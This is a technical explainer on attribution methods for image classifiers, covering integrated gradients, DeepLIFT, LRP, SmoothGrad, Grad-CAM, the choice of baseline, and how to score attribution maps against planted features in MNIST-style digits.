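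The choice between these methods matters when strokes differ in brightness. Suppose the score is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the image has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. On the straight path from zero, $x_1$ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley value gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. *Learning Important Features* calls the integrated gradients answer misleading, since both inputs are relevant. In a digit whose strokes have brightness 1 and 0.9, a network with this score needs both strokes, but the integrated gradients map would show only the fainter one.

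The converse of the dummy axiom doesn't hold. Raskutti and colleagues point out that integrated gradients can give a pixel zero even though the function depends on it, because positive and negative gradients along the path can cancel. This happens with the score $x_1(2x_2 - 1)$ and an image in which both pixels are white. The gradient for pixel 1 is $2\alpha - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1 and averages to zero. Pixel 2 therefore gets the whole score of 1, even though turning pixel 1 black lowers the score from 1 to 0. So a blank spot in an integrated gradients map is no better evidence that the classifier doesn't use those pixels than a blank spot in an occlusion map.

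### Checking the number of steps

Completeness holds for the exact integral. The sum satisfies it only approximately, so the gap measures how good the approximation is:

$$r = \frac{\left|\sum_i R_i - \big(S(x) - S(b)\big)\right|}{\left|S(x) - S(b)\right|}$$

If the score for "3" is 9 on the image and −1 on a black image, the attributions should add up to 10. If they add up to 9.2, the gap is 8% and the map needs more steps. An easy mistake is to compare the total with 9, which makes the map look accurate enough. The black image's score has to be subtracted because it is rarely exactly zero.

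Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. The position of the sample points also matters. With ten steps, the sum above uses the gradient of $\min(1, a+b)$ at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$, which is 1 at only the first four points. Each stroke therefore gets 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the total is 20% too low. If the ten points are instead at the middle of their intervals (0.05, 0.15 and so on), the gradient is 1 at five of them, and each stroke gets exactly 0.5.

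*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on this kind of error. For $m$ equal steps, the bound is $\frac{1}{2m}$ times the average rate at which the gradient changes along the path, so doubling the steps roughly halves it. The paper's method places the sample points to reduce the bound.

A small gap is necessary but doesn't show that the map is right. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the sum of the numerical integration errors for all features. Errors in single pixels can therefore cancel. If two strokes should get 4 points each and the approximation gives them 5 and 3, the total is still 8.

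Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the straight path divides into a finite number of segments, each with a constant gradient. Their algorithm finds the segment boundaries, computes one gradient per segment, and weights it by the segment's length, which gives the exact integral. They tested three networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they chose the number of steps by the completeness check, the approximate maps still differed from the exact ones by 24% to 45% on average.

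This is a serious problem for anyone who reads individual pixel values from a map, but fixing it takes little computation. On the same networks, between 137 and 269 steps on average brought the maps themselves to within 5% of the exact ones. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each interval, needed 92 to 223. Those averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact calculation wherever it is feasible. It takes a few seconds at most for many smaller networks, and it should be feasible for most digit classifiers.

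Without the exact calculation, one can compare maps made with different numbers of steps, pixel by pixel. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) did this for AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, using 300 steps as the standard, and settled on 128 steps. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), a chemistry paper, reports such checks well. It gives the completeness gap that 95% of cases stay below, which for one model fell from 3.7% at 256 steps to 0.5% at 512. It separately tests whether each attribution stays nearly the same when the number of steps doubles.

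### A comparison on ten zeros

Raskutti and colleagues compared attribution methods on MNIST with a small pretrained ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. They applied the methods to ten images of a "0": the five the network rated most likely to be a "0" and the five it rated least likely. The methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients with ten steps, and two based on Shapley values. One of these was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for many masked images.

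On the confidently classified images, plain gradients and gradient times input were both close to zero. Integrated gradients still produced a pattern because the gradients partway along the path were large. SHAP's maps were diffuse.

Raskutti and colleagues attribute the blank maps to saturation in the network's final layer. This seems to be an effect of the softmax rather than of how the network detects strokes. When two classes compete, the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between their scores. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. If the maps were computed from the probability, plain gradients had to vanish on the most confident images, regardless of the rest of the network. Maps computed from the score would not shrink for this reason.

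An earlier MNIST experiment fits this reading. In *Learning Important Features*, the methods explained the pre-softmax scores of a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy. The test subtracted the map of a target digit from that of the original digit, erased up to 157 of the highest-ranked pixels, and measured how far the network's output moved towards the target, for instance from "8" to "3". Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which the paper takes as a sign that saturation is not common on MNIST. The two networks differ in other ways too, so settling the matter would require repeating the ten-zeros comparison with scores.

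Ten steps is half the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues give. In the erasing experiment, five and ten intervals gave similar results, so ten may be enough to rank pixels on an easy network, but it may not be enough to compute accurate attribution values, given the errors that Sotoudeh and Thakur found.

The comparison of maps was also visual. Raskutti and colleagues rescaled every map to have mean zero and variance one and clipped the extremes, so the colours show the pattern within a map but not the magnitude of its values. They note that multiplying by the input removes much of the background variation. With a black baseline, this multiplication sets the attribution of every black pixel to exactly zero, so part of the neatness of an integrated gradients map comes from the digit and would be there for any network.

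SHAP's attributions may be diffuse for at least two reasons. It used 7,300 masks for 784 pixels, and Raskutti and colleagues say more masks might sharpen the result. It also compared each image with 100 background samples, so if those were other digits, the empty middle of a "0" could rightly receive some attribution.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features* introduces DeepLIFT, which runs the network once on the baseline and once on the image and records how much each unit's output changes. It then works backwards from the score, dividing each change among the inputs that caused it. Its basic rule, Rescale, replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For $\min(1, a+b)$, which a network can compute as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, the unit's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, whereas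 the gradient at the image is 0, so each stroke gets ½. Each stroke also gets ½ under $\max(0, a+b-1)$, so DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, can't distinguish the two rules.

Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' maps correlate very highly in practice, so DeepLIFT can serve as a fast substitute that needs only one backward pass. The approximation fails in networks that multiply units together, as some text models do. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately. It splits $\min(x_1, x_2)$ equally between its inputs, and it did best in the digit-erasing experiment.

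The price of DeepLIFT's speed is that its maps can depend on how a network computes its answer. Consider two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues show that these two networks always give the same output as each other. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zeros, the Rescale rule assigns the two inputs attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

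### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its weighted sum. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs added 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator so that it never divides by zero:

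$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the weighted sum that reaches unit $j$, including the unit's bias, a constant added regardless of the image. The bias also receives a share of the relevance. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ with both strokes present, the ReLU outputs zero, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to the strokes.

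ε-LRP can also fail on networks with sigmoid units, whose output is about 0.5 when their input is near zero. The rule in effect replaces each unit's slope with its output divided by its input. At an input of 0.01 that ratio is about 50, while the sigmoid's true slope there is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the attributions then pile up on a few features.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps:

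$$R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla S(x + \varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* why this helps with photographs. In very deep networks the gradient fluctuates so sharply from one input to the next that it resembles white noise, and averaging cancels the fluctuations. Too little noise leaves the map speckled, and too much makes it irrelevant to the image. Their variant multiplies each noisy gradient by the difference between the image and the noisy copy, which links SmoothGrad to integrated gradients. They report that it produced smoother maps than integrated gradients on two deep photograph classifiers. The gradient probably fluctuates much less in a digit network with two convolutional layers.

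SmoothGrad avoids the saturation problem only if the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function. For $\min(1, a+b)$ with both strokes present, the noise has to lower $a + b$ from 2 to below 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$ this practically never happens, and both strokes get zero. With $\sigma = 0.5$, which makes the noise half as strong as the ink, it happens in about 8% of the copies, so each stroke gets 0.08.

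### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM reads the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels. That layer produces a set of small arrays, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, and each records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each array to get a weight $w_k$, adds up the weighted arrays, discards negative values, and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

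*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the usual reason for choosing the last layer: it offers the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. On a small network that compromise is poor. Suppose a digit classifier has two 5 by 5 convolutional layers without padding (a border of added zeros) and a 2 by 2 pooling step between them. A 28 by 28 image shrinks to 24 by 24, then 12 by 12, then 8 by 8. Each of the 64 final values depends on a 14 by 14 block of pixels, a quarter of the image. A map from this layer may show that the upper half of a 9 matters, but it can't separate the left side of the loop from the right.

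Enlarging the array introduces a second error. Neighbouring values come from blocks only 2 pixels apart, but stretching 8 values across 28 pixels places them 3.5 pixels apart. Importance therefore appears too far from the centre of the map, by about 5 pixels at the edge, which is more than the width of most strokes. Padding the convolutional layers largely avoids this. Using an earlier layer gives a finer map, but that layer mostly detects simple edges that many digits share.

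Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying Grad-CAM's coarse map by one from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. The result looks sharp but depends less on the class. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.86 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.61 for integrated gradients, though the Guided Grad-CAM average covers only convolutional networks.

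### When the methods give the same map

Ancona and colleagues rewrote ε-LRP and DeepLIFT as gradient times input, with the derivative at each nonlinear unit replaced by a different slope. This makes it possible to prove when the methods agree.

| Condition | Methods that agree, with a baseline of zeros |
|---|---|
| The only nonlinear units are ReLUs | ε-LRP and gradient times input |
| No biases, and units that output 0 for an input of 0 | ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule |
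| ReLU units and no biases | Both of the above, and integrated gradients |
| The score is linear in the pixels | All of these, and occlusion one pixel at a time |

The first row follows from the shape of the ReLU, whose slope and ratio of output to input are both 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. On an ordinary ReLU network, an ε-LRP map and a gradient-times-input map therefore don't provide independent evidence.

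Integrated gradients is on the list in the third row because a network without biases scales with its input. Dimming the image by half halves the input to every unit, so no unit switches on or off along the path from black. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and a single step gives the exact integral, which equals gradient times input. Neither two-stroke function fits this row, because both depend on a constant threshold. For a trained classifier, the difference between the gradient-times-input and integrated gradients maps is thus a quick indication of how much its thresholds matter for a given image.

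### Replacing the straight path

Dimming a photograph evenly produces images that a classifier never saw in training, and its gradients on them may be unreliable. Several recent methods therefore replace the straight path with a curved one made by a generative model, which gradually turns random noise into a realistic picture. In the two-stroke functions, if stroke $a$ appears fully before stroke $b$ starts to appear, $a$ gets the whole score under $\min(1, a+b)$, and $b$ gets it under $\max(0, a+b-1)$. The total is 1 in both cases. With fixed endpoints, changing the path can only move credit between pixels, and it has no effect on the attributions if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels.

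Kavak and Wachinger noticed that the generative methods change both the shape of the path and its starting point, which is noise instead of a black image. To separate the two changes, they kept each generated starting point but replaced the curved path with a straight line. Their experiment compared fifteen methods on nine measures of quality, using three sets of photographs and two classifiers. For one generator, a diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 tests and worse in 3. For the other, a flow model, it was better in 10, worse in 13, and not detectably different in 25.

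The starting point made a larger difference. One measure removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and computes the area under the curve of the classifier's probability as it falls, so lower is better. Ordinary integrated gradients from a black image averaged 0.264, and the flow model's curved paths averaged 0.136. A straight line from random noise, with no generative model, averaged 0.127. Averaging over sixteen noise images lowered this to 0.090, and that method ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

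Part of this advantage may come from the test, which replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training photographs. That colour is closer to noise centred on mid-grey than to black. But noise baselines also did better at placing the map's peak on the object, a test that replaces no pixels. The experiment supports using straight lines for photographs, and there is little reason to expect curved paths to do better on digits, since a dimmed 3 is still recognisable as a 3. The preference for noise over black is harder to apply to digits, because black may be part of the object in a photograph but is the empty background in MNIST.

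## Choosing the value that stands for a missing stroke

A black baseline excludes every empty part of a digit image from the attribution map, even when the classifier relies on that part being empty.

Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - b_i$, so it gives zero attribution to any pixel that already has the baseline value. One-pixel occlusion replaces such a pixel with an identical one, so the score can't change. Gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero, so it gives zero attribution to any pixel whose value is zero. DeepLIFT and Shapley values computed from a single baseline image also give zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline. Kavak and Wachinger point out that a curved path doesn't necessarily help. If each pixel moves in only one direction from its baseline value to its image value, a pixel that starts at its final value never moves. A larger black patch can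 give an empty pixel a nonzero attribution, but only by covering nearby ink.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, regard these zeros as intended, writing that such pixels have zero attribution "by choice of the baseline". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the danger. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a zero baseline, integrated gradients would give that level no importance in a prediction that the patient is at high risk.

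### A gap that separates a 3 from an 8

Suppose a classifier tells a 3 from an 8 by one pixel in the gap on the left, where an 8 has ink. Let $g$ be the brightness of that pixel and let the score for "3" be $S = -g$. In an image of a 3, $g = 0$. The gradient is −1 everywhere, so integrated gradients gives

$$R_{\text{black}} = (0 - 0)\times(-1) = 0, \qquad R_{\text{white}} = (0 - 1)\times(-1) = +1.$$

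Occlusion gives the same results. Painting the pixel black doesn't change the score, while painting it white lowers the score from 0 to −1. Both results are correct for the same network and image. The gap is empty in both the image and the black baseline, so it can't explain any difference between them.

Subtracting the map for "8" from the map for "3" doesn't reveal the gap either, because both maps are zero there when the baseline is black. A plain gradient map shows the gap, with a value of −1, because it uses no baseline. This makes it a quick way to check for hidden gaps, as long as the score isn't saturated.

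A white baseline instead gives the ink zero attribution. Adding a stroke pixel with brightness $s$ makes $S = s - g$, where $s = 1$ and $g = 0$ in the image. The stroke pixel gets an attribution of $1 - b_s$ and the gap pixel gets $b_g$, where $b_s$ and $b_g$ are their baseline values. The rows for blur and training images below use invented but plausible brightness values.

| Baseline | $b_s$, $b_g$ | Stroke | Gap | Question it answers |
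|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | What does the ink add to an empty image? |
| White | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | What do the empty areas add, compared with ink everywhere? |
| Mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does it add that each pixel is light or dark rather than in between? |
| Blurred copy | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | What does the fine detail add? |
| Uniform noise, averaged over many draws | 0.5, 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does this image add, compared with no pattern? |
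| Training images, averaged over many draws | 0.5, 0.3 on average | 0.5 | 0.3 | Why does this image score differently from a typical digit? |
| An 8 with the same right-hand side | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Why is this a 3 rather than that 8? |

The attribution maps for the black and white baselines each add up to 1, as completeness requires, although they highlight opposite pixels. The completeness check therefore can't show which baseline to use.

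### For and against the fixed baselines

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) defend black as the baseline. They argue that people and networks both read an image from its pixel values, for which zero is the implicit starting point. This argument is more convincing for MNIST than for photographs. They also note that a network still produces class scores for an all-black image, so black is not neutral for the network.

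A white baseline makes gaps visible, but the whole background differs from it, so any empty pixel can receive attribution. MNIST contains nothing like an all-white image, so the network's gradients near one may be uninformative. A mid-grey baseline has a similar but smaller problem. Full ink and empty background both differ from it, so both can receive attribution, but it hides the half-bright pixels along the edges of strokes.

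A blurred copy of the image is an intuitive way to represent missing information, but it makes the attribution map favour edges, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. In the middle of a wide gap, the blurred image is still black, so the attribution is still zero. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) saw this bias in a classifier of apples and oranges. Blurred baselines mostly highlighted the outlines of the fruit, which would wrongly suggest that the network used shape rather than colour.

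Random noise has no single colour, so it doesn't consistently hide strokes of one colour. A single draw still matches the image at some pixels by chance, so the map has to be averaged over several draws. For a linear score, averaging over uniform noise gives the same map as using mid-grey. The two maps differ when the network responds to contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which are present in noise but not in a flat grey image.

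Another option is to move every pixel as far as the brightness range allows. On a purely black and white digit, this produces a negative, and both the stroke and the gap in the example get 1. But the negative of a 3 still has the outline of a 3, so it hardly represents a missing digit.

Another approach defines "neutral" by the network's output. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that the baseline belongs on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. The difference between two classes' scores is zero there, so the attributions for that difference add up to all of it. However, a boundary contains many images, and one still has to choose among them. Morasso and colleagues tested their rule for choosing only on synthetic data. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*,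 applies the idea to many classes by searching for the input that makes the network's probabilities as even as possible.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, the method of Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training images:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial S\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

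Here $D$ is the set of training images. Each sample uses a random training image $b$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path from $b$ to $x$, and requires only one gradient. The attributions add up to the score of $x$ minus the average score of the training images.

Expected gradients averages maps rather than images, and the two can give different results when the score isn't linear. This weakens the objection by Shih and colleagues that the average image often resembles a uniform baseline because objects appear in different places in different images. Suppose the score falls only when ink in the gap is brighter than 0.5, so $S = -\text{ReLU}(g - 0.5)$, and the gap pixel is white in 30% of training images and black in the rest. The mean image has $g = 0.3$, and the path from 0.3 to 0 never reaches the threshold, so integrated gradients from the mean image gives 0. Expected gradients gives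 0.5 for each white baseline and 0 for each black one, or 0.15 on average.

Random sampling adds noise to the map. With the linear score $S = -g$ and the same 30%, each sample gives the gap pixel an attribution of 0 or 1. Erion and colleagues averaged over 100 samples for their MNIST maps, which would give a standard error of about 0.05 around the true value of 0.3 here. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 samples and reports that expected gradients still converges more slowly than integrated gradients with one baseline.

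The method still cannot show whether a pixel matters if that pixel has the same value in every training image, such as the always-black top-left corner in MNIST. It also gives every training image equal weight, even those that make poor baselines. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead weights each baseline by a fitness score.

### An image of the rival class

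The most direct baseline for asking why an image is a 3 and not an 8 is an 8 that otherwise looks like the 3. Shih and colleagues set three requirements for such an image: the classifier must assign it to the rival class, it must look realistic, and it must be close to the original. The nearest training image of the rival class meets the first two but is often quite different from the original. They therefore train a generative network to alter the image, using the classifier to check whether the result belongs to the rival class.

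In one MNIST example, the attribution map is meant to show why a digit is a 0 and not a 6. A good baseline keeps the C-shaped part that both digits share, erases the top right and completes the lower loop. The generated baseline image did this, so the map concentrated on the differences. With a zero baseline, the map looked much like the original digit and changed little when the 0 was compared with a digit other than 6.

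They also tested integrated gradients on photographs made by pasting objects onto scenes. For two classes that share an object or a scene, they divided the average attribution in the shared area by the average in the area that differs, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio was 1.59 with a zero baseline, 0.85 with the nearest training image and 0.75 with the generated image. It partly reflects how the baseline was made, because the attribution is zero for any network wherever the baseline copies the shared area exactly.

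The same property limits what a rival-class map can show. The right-hand side that a 3 and an 8 share gets no attribution, although the network may need it to recognise either digit. The map also depends on which 8 serves as the baseline, so it's worth trying several.

### Adding a constant to every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether maps change when nothing about the classifier's behaviour does. They added a constant $m$ to every input and corrected the biases of the first layer to cancel it:

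$$x' = x + m, \qquad \beta' = \beta - w^{T}m, \qquad w^{T}x' + \beta' = w^{T}x + \beta$$

Here $w$ and $\beta$ are the weights and bias of a first-layer unit. The unit's output is unchanged, so the two networks give identical scores and gradients for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues used a fully connected MNIST network with 98.3% accuracy and shifted the pixel range by −1, from [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

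Plain gradient maps stayed the same. So did integrated gradients with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. Gradient times input changed, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. In the shifted data, a zero is white rather than black. The score $s - g$ from above shows how much depends on the scale, even when the code always says "zero":

| Pixel scale | Colour of a zero | Stroke | Gap |
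|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Black | 1 | 0 |
| −0.42 to 2.82 (MNIST with its mean subtracted, divided by its standard deviation) | Dark grey | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| −1 to 1 | Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | White | 0 | 1 |

The black baseline also failed when the shift had a pattern. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image, it appeared in the attribution map because the uniform baseline did not contain it. They designed another shift that made a cat appear over a digit in the integrated gradients map.

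Tan replies that the comparison is unfair unless the baseline shifts along with the images. For a uniform shift, Tan confirmed that shifting a zero baseline in this way restores the original map. When the image and baseline both shift by any $m$, including the checkerboard and the cat, every attribution stays the same, because $(x + m) - (b + m)$ equals $x - b$ and the gradients at corresponding points on the path are identical.

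Tan nevertheless reports that shifting the baseline did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that such a network is a new model. That can't be right if the biases cancel the shift exactly. The network may have had a convolutional first layer, which can't cancel a shift that varies across the image because it has only one bias per filter. If such a layer still pads the image with zeros, it can't cancel even a uniform shift near the border. Anyone repeating the test on a convolutional classifier should first confirm that the two networks' scores match.

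The test shows that "zero" doesn't specify a baseline unless the pixel scale is known. Integrated gradients may still be correct for a given baseline.

### No baseline wins everywhere

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 photographs. Its measure is higher when inserting the top-ranked pixels restores the prediction and deleting them removes it.

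| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The last two methods use different paths from baseline to image, and each of the three methods has a different best baseline. The choice of baseline can also change which method performs better. Guided integrated gradients outperforms ordinary integrated gradients when the baseline is a zero image, but does worse when it is a blurred copy of the input.

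In Kavak and Wachinger's tests, also on photographs, averaging across sixteen noise images did better than using a single baseline, but it required sixteen times as many gradients. With roughly equal computation, a single noise image did better than expected gradients with training images as baselines on six of the nine measures and worse on three. In the pixel-removal test, expected gradients still did better than integrated gradients with a black baseline.

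Tan's comparison, which includes digits, erases the pixels that a map marks as positive and measures how uncertain the network becomes. On a fully connected MNIST network, the maximum-entropy baseline scored highest, with 0.321 against 0.250 for black and 0.188 for white. On a convolutional MNIST network it scored 0.511, behind both a uniform grey chosen by the same entropy rule (0.542) and a plain zero (0.531). On CIFAR10, Gaussian noise scored highest. The test may have favoured the maximum-entropy baseline, because erased pixels took their values from it, but it still didn't consistently score highest.

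Given these results, it makes more sense to choose a baseline for the question at hand, before seeing the maps, than to look for a universally best one.

### What to report

At a minimum, anyone publishing an attribution map should show maps from two baselines and state the pixel scale, each baseline's value on that scale, and the classifier's score for each baseline. A caption might read: "Integrated gradients for the '3' score (9.0). Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Left: black baseline, score −1.0. Right: white baseline, score −4.0."

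Black and white baselines work well together for digits because no pixel can equal both. If a region is blank in both maps, matching the baseline can't be the only reason, although opposing gradients could still have cancelled. If the claim concerns two digits, a third map should use an image of the rival digit as its baseline. Where the maps disagree, the claim must state the comparison, as in "Compared with an 8 of the same shape, the empty gap on the left raised the score for '3' by 4 points."

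## Planting known features in training images and scoring maps against them

A planted feature is a pattern that an experimenter adds to training images so that it predicts the label. The experimenter knows which pixels make up the pattern, so they can compare an attribution map with those pixels. This test takes seven steps on a digit classifier.

1. Choose a pattern, such as a ten-pixel stroke near the edge of the image, and draw it in every image of one class.
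2. Remove whatever else predicts the label, because a network that can tell the classes apart some other way may ignore the pattern.
3. Train the network and measure its accuracy on new images.
4. Change the pattern and record the score. Erase it where it is present, draw it where it is missing, and erase parts of it. Then leave it alone and change the digit behind it.
5. Make the attribution maps.
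6. Score each map against the pattern's pixels.
7. Score some comparison maps in the same way. These don't involve the network at all: random numbers, the output of an edge filter, or the image itself.

Step 4 determines which parts of the pattern belong in the known answer. Suppose erasing the whole stroke lowers the score from 8 to −4, so the network uses something in it. If erasing the upper half lowers the score just as much and erasing the lower half doesn't change it, only the upper half belongs in the known answer. If erasing either half alone doesn't change the score, the halves are redundant and both belong in the known answer.

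Step 7 is included because a white stroke on a dark background has sharp edges, which an edge filter will find without any information about the network. Finding the stroke is therefore only weak evidence that an attribution method shows what the network uses.

### Making the network need the pattern

Researchers can easily plant a pattern that a network doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test on photographs of dogs and birds, in which each class had its own kind of background. The test treated the background as the known answer because a network could reach high accuracy from it alone. But they found that a network trained on those images could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone.

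*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) tests attribution methods on pairs of networks and pairs of images in which a feature should matter more in one than in the other, so it doesn't require knowing the feature's exact importance. Zhou and colleagues object that the benchmark still assumes a scene classifier relies on an object that predicts the scene, when the classifier could rely on the background alone.

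Their own remedy is to spoil the original labels before planting anything. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. A network that ignores the pattern then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, each image has an equal chance of getting either label, so its original content doesn't help predict the label. The experimenter then draws the pattern according to the new labels. A network without access to the pattern would classify at least 60% of 200 test images correctly only about 0.3% of the time, and at least 95% practically never.

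The ground truth must include places where the planted pattern could have appeared. If images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of the other have one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct every pixel that any version of the pattern would alter, even if that pixel is unaltered in the image being explained.

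One study trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species with random labels, altering the images by blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and in these the altered region should have received nearly all the attribution. None of the five attribution methods tested did this consistently. The best, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with the 40% that an even spread would have put there.

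The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which fits the problem with baselines, since they can hide a watermark more easily than they can create one. In most cases, the share of attribution on the altered region did not clearly rise as training made the network more accurate, although it did for SHAP with watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ to make the bird partly useful again. For a perfect classifier, a Shapley calculation based on accuracy gives the pattern at least $1.5 - r$ of the total attribution, or at least 70% when $r = 0.8$. As $r$ increased, SHAP's attributions followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

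Expecting nearly 100% of the attribution to fall on the pattern at $r = 0.5$ is slightly too strict, because a map attributes the classifier's score, while accuracy depends only on its decisions. Suppose the pattern moves the score by 20 points and the bird moves it by 4. The bird never changes the decision, so accuracy is perfect, but a correct map could still put a sixth of its attribution on the bird. Step 4 therefore also changes what lies behind the pattern.

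### Scoring a map against the pattern

Let $F$ be the set of planted pixels, $k$ their number, and $T_k$ the $k$ pixels with the largest attributions in absolute value. Precision at $k$ is the share of those top pixels that belong to the pattern:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|T_k \cap F|}{k}$$

Mass accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues call attribution percentage, uses the amounts:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

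Absolute values are appropriate here because a stroke that lowers a score is still one the network uses. A test that concerns only evidence for a class should discard the negative values.

Suppose a 10 by 10 image contains a planted stroke of ten pixels. Map A gives five stroke pixels 12 units of attribution each, five background pixels 8 units each, and every other pixel zero. Map B gives nine stroke pixels 20 units each, the tenth stroke pixel zero, and all 90 background pixels 3 units each.

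| Score | Map A | Map B | Random map, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mass accuracy | 60/100 = 0.6 | 180/450 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit | 0.1 |

Map B has the higher precision because precision depends only on how the pixels rank, and no hazy background pixel ranks above the nine stroke pixels. Its mass accuracy is lower because the haze adds up to more than the stroke. Mass accuracy doesn't penalize a map for leaving out most of the stroke, so a map whose only red pixel is on the stroke would score 1.

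The pointing game measures the share of images in which the map's highest pixel lies on the known feature. Nothing else about the map affects the score. Some papers use the name more loosely for any comparison between a map and a marked region.

Intersection over union, another common score, divides the number of pixels that two regions share by the number in either region. If the map's region is its top $k$ pixels and precision is $p$, the score is $p/(2-p)$, so map A gets 0.33 and map B gets 0.82. On any one image, it ranks maps in the same order as precision does.

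None of these scores distinguishes a near miss from a wild one. The earth mover's distance does. It treats attribution as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to move them onto the known answer:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

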